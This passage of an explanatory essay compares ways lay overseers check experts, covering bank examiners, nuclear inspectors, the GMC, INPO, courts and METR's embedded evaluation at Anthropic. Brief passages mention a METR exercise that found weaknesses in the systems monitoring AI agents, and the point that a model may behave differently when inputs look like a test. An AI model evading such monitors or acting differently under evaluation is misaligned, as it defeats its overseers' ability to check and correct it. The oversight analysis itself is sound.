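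It is less clear how much a board's attention improves care. In the American survey, boards of high-performing hospitals were much more active on quality than boards of low-performing ones. *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) also found that hospitals with better board and management practices scored better on clinical quality. The link between board attention and hospital performance was weaker in England.

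All these studies compare hospitals at a single point in time, so they can't separate cause from effect. A good hospital may attract directors who care about quality, and directors may like discussing quality more when the figures are good. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned training to some boards and counted the deaths afterwards, though such a trial would be fairly cheap. A chair who wrongly thinks the hospital is above average can often find out from figures the government already publishes.

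## Bringing expertise in: expert directors, examiners and resident inspectors

A hospital board that has trouble interpreting death rates can appoint a director who knows how. Regulators go further and station trained people inside the banks and power plants they oversee. In October 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators desks in its offices for much the same purpose. An overseer who brings in expertise will probably miss less, but the new expert may come to see things the way the specialists being overseen do, and will need their cooperation to learn anything.

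### Directors who understand finance

The 2008 crisis let economists check whether banks with better-qualified boards lost less money. Large German banks have a separate supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime crisis and board (in-) competence*, looked up the careers of 592 supervisory board members at the country's 29 largest banks. As they explained on the economics website VoxEU, they scored each member on 14 yes-or-no questions, three about education, six about finance and five about management. Members earned one point for each qualification, such as having worked in a bank or having experience of financial markets.

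Boards of private banks scored significantly higher than boards of state-owned banks on all three subjects. Banks with more competent boards also had lower average losses in the crisis, according to the follow-up by Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*

State ownership may explain part of this. Until July 2005, German governments guaranteed the debts of their regional banks. Many of these banks borrowed heavily before the guarantees ended and then had to invest the money, often in American mortgage securities. A state bank with an excellent board might still have lost a lot, and 29 banks are too few to separate the effects of ownership and expertise with much confidence.

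Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had no shareholders, and local politicians had a large say in who ran them. In *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (2010), Cuñat and Garicano asked why some cajas had lent so much more to the property business than others. The make-up of the board, including the role of political parties in it, explained little, but the chairman's background explained more. Cajas tended to have worse loans if the chairman had no postgraduate education, had never worked in banking or had come from politics. LSE, the London university where both economists worked, quotes a Spanish official who credits this finding with encouraging the government to professionalise the boards. However, many chairmen ran their cajas day to day, so the study is about good managers as well as good overseers.

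American evidence points the other way. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied the independent directors of US banks, who are not part of management. Banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk before the crisis. These banks did slightly better than others during the boom and much worse after it ended.

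All three findings can be true, because a director who understands a risk may decide to accept it. For example, suppose a hypothetical bank has $5 of shareholders' money behind every $100 of assets and is considering two deals. Each has a 10 percent chance of losing $40. Otherwise, one earns $4 and the other earns 30 cents. If either deal fails, shareholders lose only their $5, and depositors or the government lose the remaining $35.

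| | The $4 deal | The 30-cent deal |
|---|---|---|
| Average result for everyone together | −$0.40 | −$3.73 |
| Average result for shareholders | +$3.10 | −$0.23 |

An expert director who is loyal to the shareholders will approve the $4 deal and refuse the 30-cent deal. A layman's decisions are harder to predict. If he approves whatever the managers propose, replacing him with an expert prevents the 30-cent deal and makes the bank safer. If he is nervous and refuses anything that could lose $40, replacing him makes the bank riskier. The German state banks that bought AAA mortgage securities for a little extra interest seem to have had credulous directors. American boards before 2007 may have had more nervous ones, or banks planning to take more risk may have recruited directors who understood it.

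In Aghion and Tirole's terms, appointing an expert makes a board more likely to be informed, but doesn't align its interests with the public's. Directors also need more than general expertise, as Robert Rubin's experience at Citigroup showed.

Germany has since passed laws to improve bank boards, but Hau and colleagues found that competence had improved only slightly, with public banks lagging. They want supervisors to measure and report each board's competence. This would cost little, since most of the information is in the directors' published biographies.

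### Examiners inside the bank

Bank examiners work for the public, so they have no reason to favour the $4 deal. At the largest American banks they have offices in the building and can use the bank's internal systems and question its staff. If they find a problem, they normally start by telling the bank in writing that it must fix it. They can then lower the bank's rating or negotiate an agreement before resorting to formal orders. Examiners evidently do some good, because when a US savings-bank supervisor lost most of its examiners in an office move in 1983, the institutions it oversaw took more risk.

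But before 2008, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside several banks that later needed rescuing. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a former banker who taught finance at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim interviewed the staff and had free access to internal documents.

Many of the people Beim interviewed thought that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Supervisors were slow to look for problems and did not press hard when they found them. Staff were afraid to speak up, and their habit of seeking agreement among many colleagues weakened their conclusions. This is a form of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of those it regulates. One employee told Beim that they saw the capture set in within three weeks on the job.

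This can happen without bribery, because an examiner depends on the bank's staff for explanations every day, and they are more helpful to someone they like. They are also often better paid and better informed about their own products, so an examiner who disagrees with them has good reason to wonder whether he has missed something. Beim's evidence came from people looking back on a disaster, who may have been too hard on themselves, but they were describing their own workplace and had little to gain from making it look bad.

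Beim recommended hiring people who would argue, and rewarding them for it. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in banking, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and lost her job after seven months. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change her conclusion. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her because of that conclusion. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so no court decided who was right.

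### The 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. It had grown from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and had put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the Fed's oversight of the bank. In his report that April, he said examiners had 31 findings open against the bank when it failed, about three times the usual number for similar banks. In 2021 they had sent it six findings about its plans for a shortage of cash, but they still rated its liquidity satisfactory. In August 2022 they decided to draw up an agreement that would commit the bank to improvements. They had not finished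 drafting it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

The examiners were slower to act on the bonds. They discussed interest-rate risk in three annual reviews but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. Meanwhile, the bank had improved its risk figures without selling any bonds, by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. JPMorgan's traders had done something similar a decade earlier when they changed their VaR model.

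Silicon Valley Bank's examiners detected serious errors in time to act on them. They would score quite well on the definition of oversight capacity used for the house buyer, but the bank still failed. Barr blamed slow procedures, a habit of collecting more evidence before acting, and a policy change after 2018 that encouraged lighter supervision. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, disputed how much the policy change had mattered. Staffing probably contributed too. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent while the number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3 percent.

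Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law. This encourages bankers to be frank and avoids starting a run on a bank with a fixable problem. But the depositors with the most to lose could not know about the 31 findings. Confidentiality also makes it hard to judge examiners fairly, because the public learns what they found at banks that failed but almost nothing about the failures they prevented.

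### A hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s, and after Three Mile Island it put them at every site. Most sites have had at least two. Inspectors live nearby and must normally move on within seven years, so that they don't become too attached to the plant. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them free office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid it from warning staff that an inspector is coming.

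In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had wrongly interrupted emergency cooling in 1977, found a hole in the reactor's lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed for the job, still held in the cooling water. The NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage in the preceding year had been about 6 in 1,000, roughly 60 times the once-in-10,000-years rate that regulators commonly use as a target.

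There had been clues for several years. Boric acid and rust kept clogging the filters of a radiation monitor, and by 2001 workers were changing them every other day instead of every month. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the NRC's inspectors knew about boric acid deposits but had not recognised how serious they were. Specialists at headquarters understood this kind of corrosion much better, but they were not at the plant to see the filters.

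The NRC nearly stopped the plant in time. In August 2001, after cracked nozzles turned up at another plant, it asked owners of similar reactors to check theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how well it had inspected the lid, and in 2006 it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

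Giving inspectors the same access as employees is therefore less useful if the employees have stopped looking for problems, or if the inspectors can't tell which of the many things they see are dangerous. A resident inspector also has to hand the case to an agency, which may bargain with the plant's operator. The NRC responded with better training on boric acid and more attention to small leaks, both of which seem sensible.

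### Fukushima and the dependent regulator

The NRC could at least call on its own corrosion experts. Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had much less expertise. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its officials moved to other posts every few years.

After the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. The commission reported in 2012 that the relationship between regulator and regulated had been reversed. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), knew far more about its reactors than the officials did, and used this advantage to delay or weaken rules. The officials depended on the industry to tell them what was practical. Since 2006 both TEPCO and the regulator had known that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off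 all its power, but TEPCO did not fix the problem and the regulator did not require it to.

Documents released in 2012 contain an even plainer example. In the early 1990s, a government working group was considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and it asked the power companies to draft the explanation of why this was unnecessary.

Some of this resembles the New York Fed, but the cause was partly different. The examiners Beim studied generally knew enough to challenge a bank but were reluctant to do so, while Japan's officials often could not have written the rule without TEPCO's help. Encouraging dissent would do little for a regulator that lacks the expertise. In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a new one outside the ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

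### Evaluators inside an AI company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside examiner who works inside the overseen organisation with access close to that of its staff. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He suggested Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that had already examined models for several AI companies, as an evaluator. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also supported the idea.

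On 15 October Anthropic announced that its work with METR had begun. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read that information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

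METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, on varying terms. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR read drafts of the company's risk report with and without redactions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported part of a later risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

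METR's largest study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, so it started before the new arrangement. METR wanted to know whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on staffing and on the computing power used for training, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

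Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Some members disagreed, and METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised it. Its main calculation, which used a score that combines many tests, gave 1.9. Other reasonable ways of weighing the tests gave 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica notes that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

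METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speed-up. It tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of it by October. Employees who answered informal polls thought AI made them 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run.

The study also compared what Anthropic knew with what it had told the public. In August the company had published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. A private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*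 (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have found this out from the public report, so the access clearly had some value, but readers have to take much of it on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and published a table describing what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair concern if faster progress is the danger, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

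If METR's estimate is right, progress during the 11 weeks of the study was about what 22 weeks would have brought at the old pace. If an evaluator takes three months to write a report on a company, the report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

### Three kinds of resident

Amodei defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. NRC resident inspectors are at least as close a comparison, because federal rules already guarantee them the same access as plant employees.

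| | Resident bank examiners | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, records and staff, by law | Same as regular employees, by federal rule | Close to the in-house risk team's, by the company's consent |
| Staffing | Full-time teams at the largest banks | Usually at least two per site, backed by specialists elsewhere | Six people |
| Who pays them | The regulator; at the OCC, mainly from fees on banks | The NRC, mostly from fees on plant owners | METR, from donations; AI companies give it free use of models |
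| Publication | Findings normally confidential | Most inspection reports public | Own conclusions public, subject to redaction |
| Power to compel | Can lead to orders, fines, removal of managers or closure | Can lead to fines or a shutdown | None |

METR's people can publish more than a bank examiner can. Plant owners and banks also pay for their own regulators, but they can't withhold the money from one they dislike. The largest difference, in the last row, is that examiners and inspectors report to an agency that can close a bank or plant, while METR has no such agency behind it. Examiners and inspectors don't usually close anything themselves.

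### Objections and replies

Hill thinks this makes the comparison with banking misleading. She told CNBC that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they amount to an internal compliance department, which the company could set up without government help. 凤凰网科技 also reports her view that anyone who really believes AI could destroy society should want an independent supervisor able to pull the plug. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, would judge an audit by whether a bad result has consequences. If it has none, she calls the exercise "audit washing".

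Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto. He argues that they can still find risks the developer missed and make sure it knows about them before it decides. METR's *Updates* page offers some evidence for this. It lists an exercise in March 2026 in which one employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A company has more reason to fix weaknesses like these than to delay a profitable model because an evaluator thinks it should.

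Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had far more power than METR but failed to use it in time, so adding coercive power would not be enough. But the bank's case doesn't show that such power is unnecessary. Although METR had no power to force a correction, the bank's examiners could have forced one in 2021 if they had acted sooner.

Amodei moved some way towards the critics in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. The legislation would let the government block risky training. Evaluators would then have roughly the role of a resident inspector, who gathers evidence and leaves it to an agency to issue orders. Congress has not enacted this, and until it does, an evaluator's access depends on the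 company's goodwill. Nolan (2026) calls evaluators' access to Anthropic "permanent" in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough. By its own account, some of METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stand aside under the rules for accountants. Raji has similar concerns about personal relationships, the lack of any duty to rotate evaluators, and the hiring of staff from the companies. Joe Benton, for example, recently left Anthropic to work on embedded evaluation at METR.

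METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive financially without Anthropic's favour. Its willingness to contradict the company's public report is also some evidence of independence. But without that favour it would lose its access, and most of its influence depends on access. Beim's interviews suggest that money is only part of the problem, since New York Fed examiners drew their salaries from the Fed and still deferred to banks. Rotation may help a little. The NRC's seven-year limit would be far too long for AI, but any limit that gave an evaluator time to do useful work would be at least as long as the three weeks that Beim's witness mentioned.

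Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially.

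A pooled fund would be easier to create than a supply of qualified people. Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees American auditors, says that AI evaluators must be able to check the system and its outputs as well as the company's procedures, and that very few people can. Many of these people have worked at the companies or have friends there. An overseer that excluded all of them might end up like Japan's nuclear regulator, which had to ask the industry what was possible. It seems better to accept some former employees, disclose their ties and keep them away from their old teams.

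Even a large and independent team would need standards to check against. A resident inspector can check a plant against its licence, and a bank examiner can check a bank against the capital rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standard safety claims that outsiders could verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence, so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop. Anthropic's redactions make that harder, because six people at METR have seen evidence that hundreds of capable researchers have not.

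Raji proposes that a body independent of the companies decide who qualifies as an evaluator, what evaluators may inspect and who must receive their findings. That would deal with several of these complaints, though Hill warns that continuous supervision is expensive and tends to favour large companies that can afford it.

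## Setting experts to judge experts: peers, rivals and courts

An overseer who can't find enough independent experts can still make some use of experts who aren't independent by having them check each other. A patient asks for a second opinion, and a court hears expert witnesses from both sides. The overseer still has to decide whom to believe when the experts disagree and how much weight to give their agreement, but doesn't have to judge the work directly.

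### Two surveyors

Suppose the house buyer hires a second surveyor, who tells her the roof timbers are rotten. She now has two opinions and can't assess either. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked what could justify her in believing one surveyor over the other, and suggested five kinds of evidence.

She can start by letting the surveyors argue. She won't be able to check most of what they say about wood, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. But a well-coached witness can also answer quickly and smoothly.

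She can also ask other surveyors which of the two they agree with, and check the credentials of both. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have learned what the examiners believe. But the two surveyors probably both have credentials, and the others may only be repeating what somebody famous told them.

Then she can ask who is paying each expert. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may have chosen better drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Looking at interests doesn't help much if both experts have something to gain, or if everyone in the profession shares the same bias.

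The last kind of evidence, an expert's track record, may be the best. A statement that only an expert can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people can't say now whether it will happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will know. An astronomer with a long run of correct predictions must know something, even if nobody else understands the method. But jurors can't look up a witness's past predictions, and an expert on core melts has hardly any.

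Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that a novice would need expertise to apply Goldman's tests. For example, to tell whether scientists agree for good reasons, she has to know how much people in that field ought to rely on each other's work. Climate sceptics also have credentials and fluent debaters, and they accuse their opponents of bias. Levy argues that people have usually already settled the disputes that the tests could easily settle, so the tests are least useful in the disputes that remain. He thinks people use them mainly to extend the trust they already have, which doesn't help someone who started out trusting the wrong people.

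That seems right for a citizen watching a public argument, but an overseer with formal powers can do more. A regulator can demand a bank's old forecasts and compare them with what happened, or give several specialists the same problem, as the Basel Committee did.

### When agreement means something

Suppose half of the houses like the buyer's have sound roofs. A typical surveyor passes 90 percent of sound roofs and, by mistake, 30 percent of rotten ones. If he passes hers, the odds that it is sound go from even to 3 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.3), a 75 percent chance. If a second surveyor agrees, Goldman's method is to multiply those odds by another ratio:

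P(second passes it | first passed it, roof sound) ÷ P(second passes it | first passed it, roof rotten)

The size of this ratio depends on how the second surveyor reached his opinion.

| Second surveyor, who also passes the roof | Ratio | Chance the roof is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 1 | 75% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise inspects it himself | 1.46 | 81% |
| Always inspects it himself | 3 | 90% |

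A hundred surveyors who copied the first would still leave the buyer at 75 percent. But the second surveyor can read the first report and look for mistakes in it, as long as he would sometimes reject a roof that the first had wrongly passed.

Two surveyors can also inspect separately and make the same mistake, perhaps because they trained at the same college and neither learned to look behind the chimney. This is the same problem as with the emergency pumps. Paying a second surveyor is a waste if he has the same blind spots as the first.

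Experts' interests matter as well as their errors. Suppose half of all roofs are sound, and the seller's surveyor passes every sound roof and 80 percent of rotten ones. His approval raises the chance that a roof is sound only from 50 to 56 percent. This is one reason to discount the credit ratings that CDO sellers paid for. But a roof he condemns is certainly rotten, because he passes all the sound ones. An expert who speaks against his own interest is much more believable, so it meant a lot when Hanauer admitted at the emergency-cooling hearings that a dissenting colleague knew more about the subject than he did.

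*Living with Ignorance* (Guerrero, 2016) suggests that novices may usually face experts who could all be biased. In that case, it helps to find experts with opposing biases. If a house seller's surveyor and a builder hoping to sell the buyer a new roof both say the old one is fine, the buyer can probably believe them.

### Doctors judging doctors

Professions have long argued that only their own members can judge their work. Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) has kept the register of doctors since 1858, and for most of that time doctors held nearly all its seats. They had the necessary expertise, but they were judging people much like themselves.

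In 1976 a court convicted Harold Shipman of forging prescriptions to get an opioid for his own use. The General Medical Council sent him a warning letter and let him go on practising, and he committed nearly all his murders after that.

Colleagues also checked Shipman's work routinely, because a second doctor had to confirm the cause of death before a cremation. Doctors from a nearby practice signed the forms for many of his victims, relying largely on what he told them. Requiring a second certificate for every death would therefore be a good way to catch a murderer only if the second doctor also read the records or talked to the family.

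One doctor at that practice, Linda Reynolds, did notice how many of Shipman's patients were dying, and she told the coroner in March 1998. The police asked a doctor at the local health authority to look at some of the patients' records, and he saw nothing suspicious. Shipman killed three more people before his arrest that September.

Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2004 that the GMC had acted too much in the interests of doctors and not enough in those of patients. She wanted to end the majority held by elected doctors. Lay people already had 40 percent of the seats, and from 2009 they had half. The doctors on the council were also no longer elected by their colleagues and had to apply for appointment like the other members.

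A lay member of the General Medical Council (GMC), such as a retired headteacher, can't tell whether a dose of morphine was too high. She is there because she has less reason than another doctor to sympathise with the doctor who gave it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, lay members bring the overseer's interests closer to the public's (α) but don't add to what the overseer knows (e). It's hard to say how many patients lay members have protected, because the GMC also lowered its standard of proof in 2008 and, in 2012, began requiring regular checks on every doctor's fitness to practise.

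Doctors also have little to gain from reporting each other. A surgeon in Leeds doesn't lose patients because of a bad surgeon in Bristol, while a doctor who complains about a colleague may suffer for it. Stephen Bolsin, the anaesthetist who raised the alarm at Bristol, later left for a job in Australia. The GMC struck off Wisheart and Roylance in 1998, about three years after the last of the surgery that the Bristol inquiry examined.

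### Why reactor owners police each other

Owners of nuclear plants have a much stronger reason to worry about their colleagues, because a serious accident at the worst plant in the country could ruin all of them. After Three Mile Island, Kemeny's commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Rees describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation.

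Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an accident at any plant would cost each of 26 utilities $1 billion in lost business and new regulations. One careless utility has a 1 percent chance of an accident each year and could eliminate it by spending $20 million a year. Its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, so it saves money by doing nothing. But its carelessness costs the other 25 an expected $250 million a year in total, so they would gain a great deal by making it spend the $20 million.

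The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, described its inspections. Every two years a team of about 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. About a third are INPO's own inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it doesn't have the Japanese regulator's problem of knowing less than the companies. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

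INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives privately and reads out each plant's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges less to insure plants with good ones.

INPO's best-known success was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. The NRC shut down both working reactors on 31 March 1987, after receiving allegations that control-room operators were sleeping on duty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The outcome showed the industry that INPO had influence, but more than two years of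 peer pressure had not fixed the plant before the NRC closed it.

Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the two effects are hard to separate. INPO's regular inspections did not prevent the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

The owners share an interest in avoiding embarrassment as well as accidents. INPO's reports are confidential, which has much the same benefits and drawbacks as keeping bank examiners' findings secret. The GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place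 of its own inspections, although the NRC had cut back one type of inspection in 1982 partly because INPO was doing similar work.

This division of labour is under strain in 2026. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Meanwhile, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's own safety culture. He calls INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

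A start-up with one small reactor has less to lose from an accident than a utility with ten large ones, so it has less reason to join INPO. The utilities have good reason to want it inspected, but membership is voluntary. They may have to rely on insurers, who often look at INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor.

### Judges and the evidence on lead

In court, the people checking an expert's work often want it to fail. A company that dislikes a regulation will pay its own scientists to find mistakes in the regulator's evidence, and campaigners may attack the same regulation for being too weak. This is a good way to expose mistakes, but a judge with no scientific training then has to decide which ones matter.

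In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction in the lead content of gasoline. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued. The law allowed the EPA to restrict additives that "will endanger" public health, but studies had not settled how much of the lead in people's blood came from cars. Two of the three judges who first heard the case at the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the EPA had misread the law and, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, that its evidence would have been insufficient even if it hadn't. In 1976 all nine judges reheard *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* and upheld the regulation five to four.

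Two judges in the majority disagreed about how courts should review technical decisions. David Bazelon, the chief judge, thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He wanted courts to make sure that an agency had explained its reasoning and exposed it to criticism from scientists and the public. Harold Leventhal replied that the law expects judges to learn whatever background science they need, and that they can't review a technical decision properly without it.

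The Ethyl case contains evidence for both of them. Judges on both sides went through the studies in detail and disagreed about whether the research was good enough. Lead turned out to be at least as harmful as the EPA feared, so the dissenters' careful reading had led them to underrate a real danger, as Bazelon might have expected.

But the dissenters also complained that the EPA had relied on studies so new that outsiders had barely had a chance to comment. The majority answered that those studies had played no part in the decision to regulate. To tell who was right, a judge had to know which studies the EPA's argument depended on. Nobody could answer this procedural question without learning some of the science, which supports Leventhal.

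### The Supreme Court and nuclear waste

Bazelon soon applied his approach to nuclear power. The AEC had adopted a rule on the environmental effects of reactor waste. Its evidence on storing the waste came largely from a short statement by one staff member, whom opponents could not cross-examine. Bazelon's court found this inadequate and set the relevant parts of the rule aside.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978). It held that if an agency has followed the procedures required by law, judges can't impose others they think would be better. Myron Cherry, who had effectively questioned the AEC's experts about emergency cooling, argued the losing side of a companion case.

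The appeals court still had to decide whether the evidence supported the rule, and it objected to the NRC's assumption that buried waste would never release any radioactive material into the environment. In 1983 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court again, by eight votes to none, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*. Justice O'Connor wrote that when the NRC makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". A speaker at a panel discussion published by the Environmental Law Reporter in 2001 described this as essentially using Bazelon's own words against him.

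Together the two decisions made it hard for judges to demand a better hearing or to look closely at a regulator's predictions, and they gave regulators the most freedom where the evidence was weakest. In the Court's defence, somebody had to make the prediction, and judges were no better qualified to make it than the NRC. According to Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, the NRC had also disclosed the uncertainty and made cautious estimates elsewhere in its calculations.

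One alternative was a "science court", which the GAO discussed as an option for the EPA. Scientists would cross-examine each other before a judge and a panel of experienced scientists, who would decide the facts. The judge would not have had to decide them alone, but someone would still have had to find panel members with no stake in the answer.

Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2015), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies*, read all the court decisions on challenges to the science behind the EPA's national air-quality standards. In the early cases, judges admitted that they had no good way to assess the science. Over the next two decades, the EPA began to explain how it would weigh the evidence, so judges could take on the more modest task of checking whether it had done what it said. Their reviews became more rigorous, and Fisher and colleagues think this encouraged the EPA to reason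 more carefully.

They chose the air-quality programme as a best case, and one of them worked for the EPA, so other agencies may not have improved as much. But any lay overseer can try the same thing, because noticing that a specialist has departed from a method takes much less expertise than devising the method.

### Negligence and the customs of doctors

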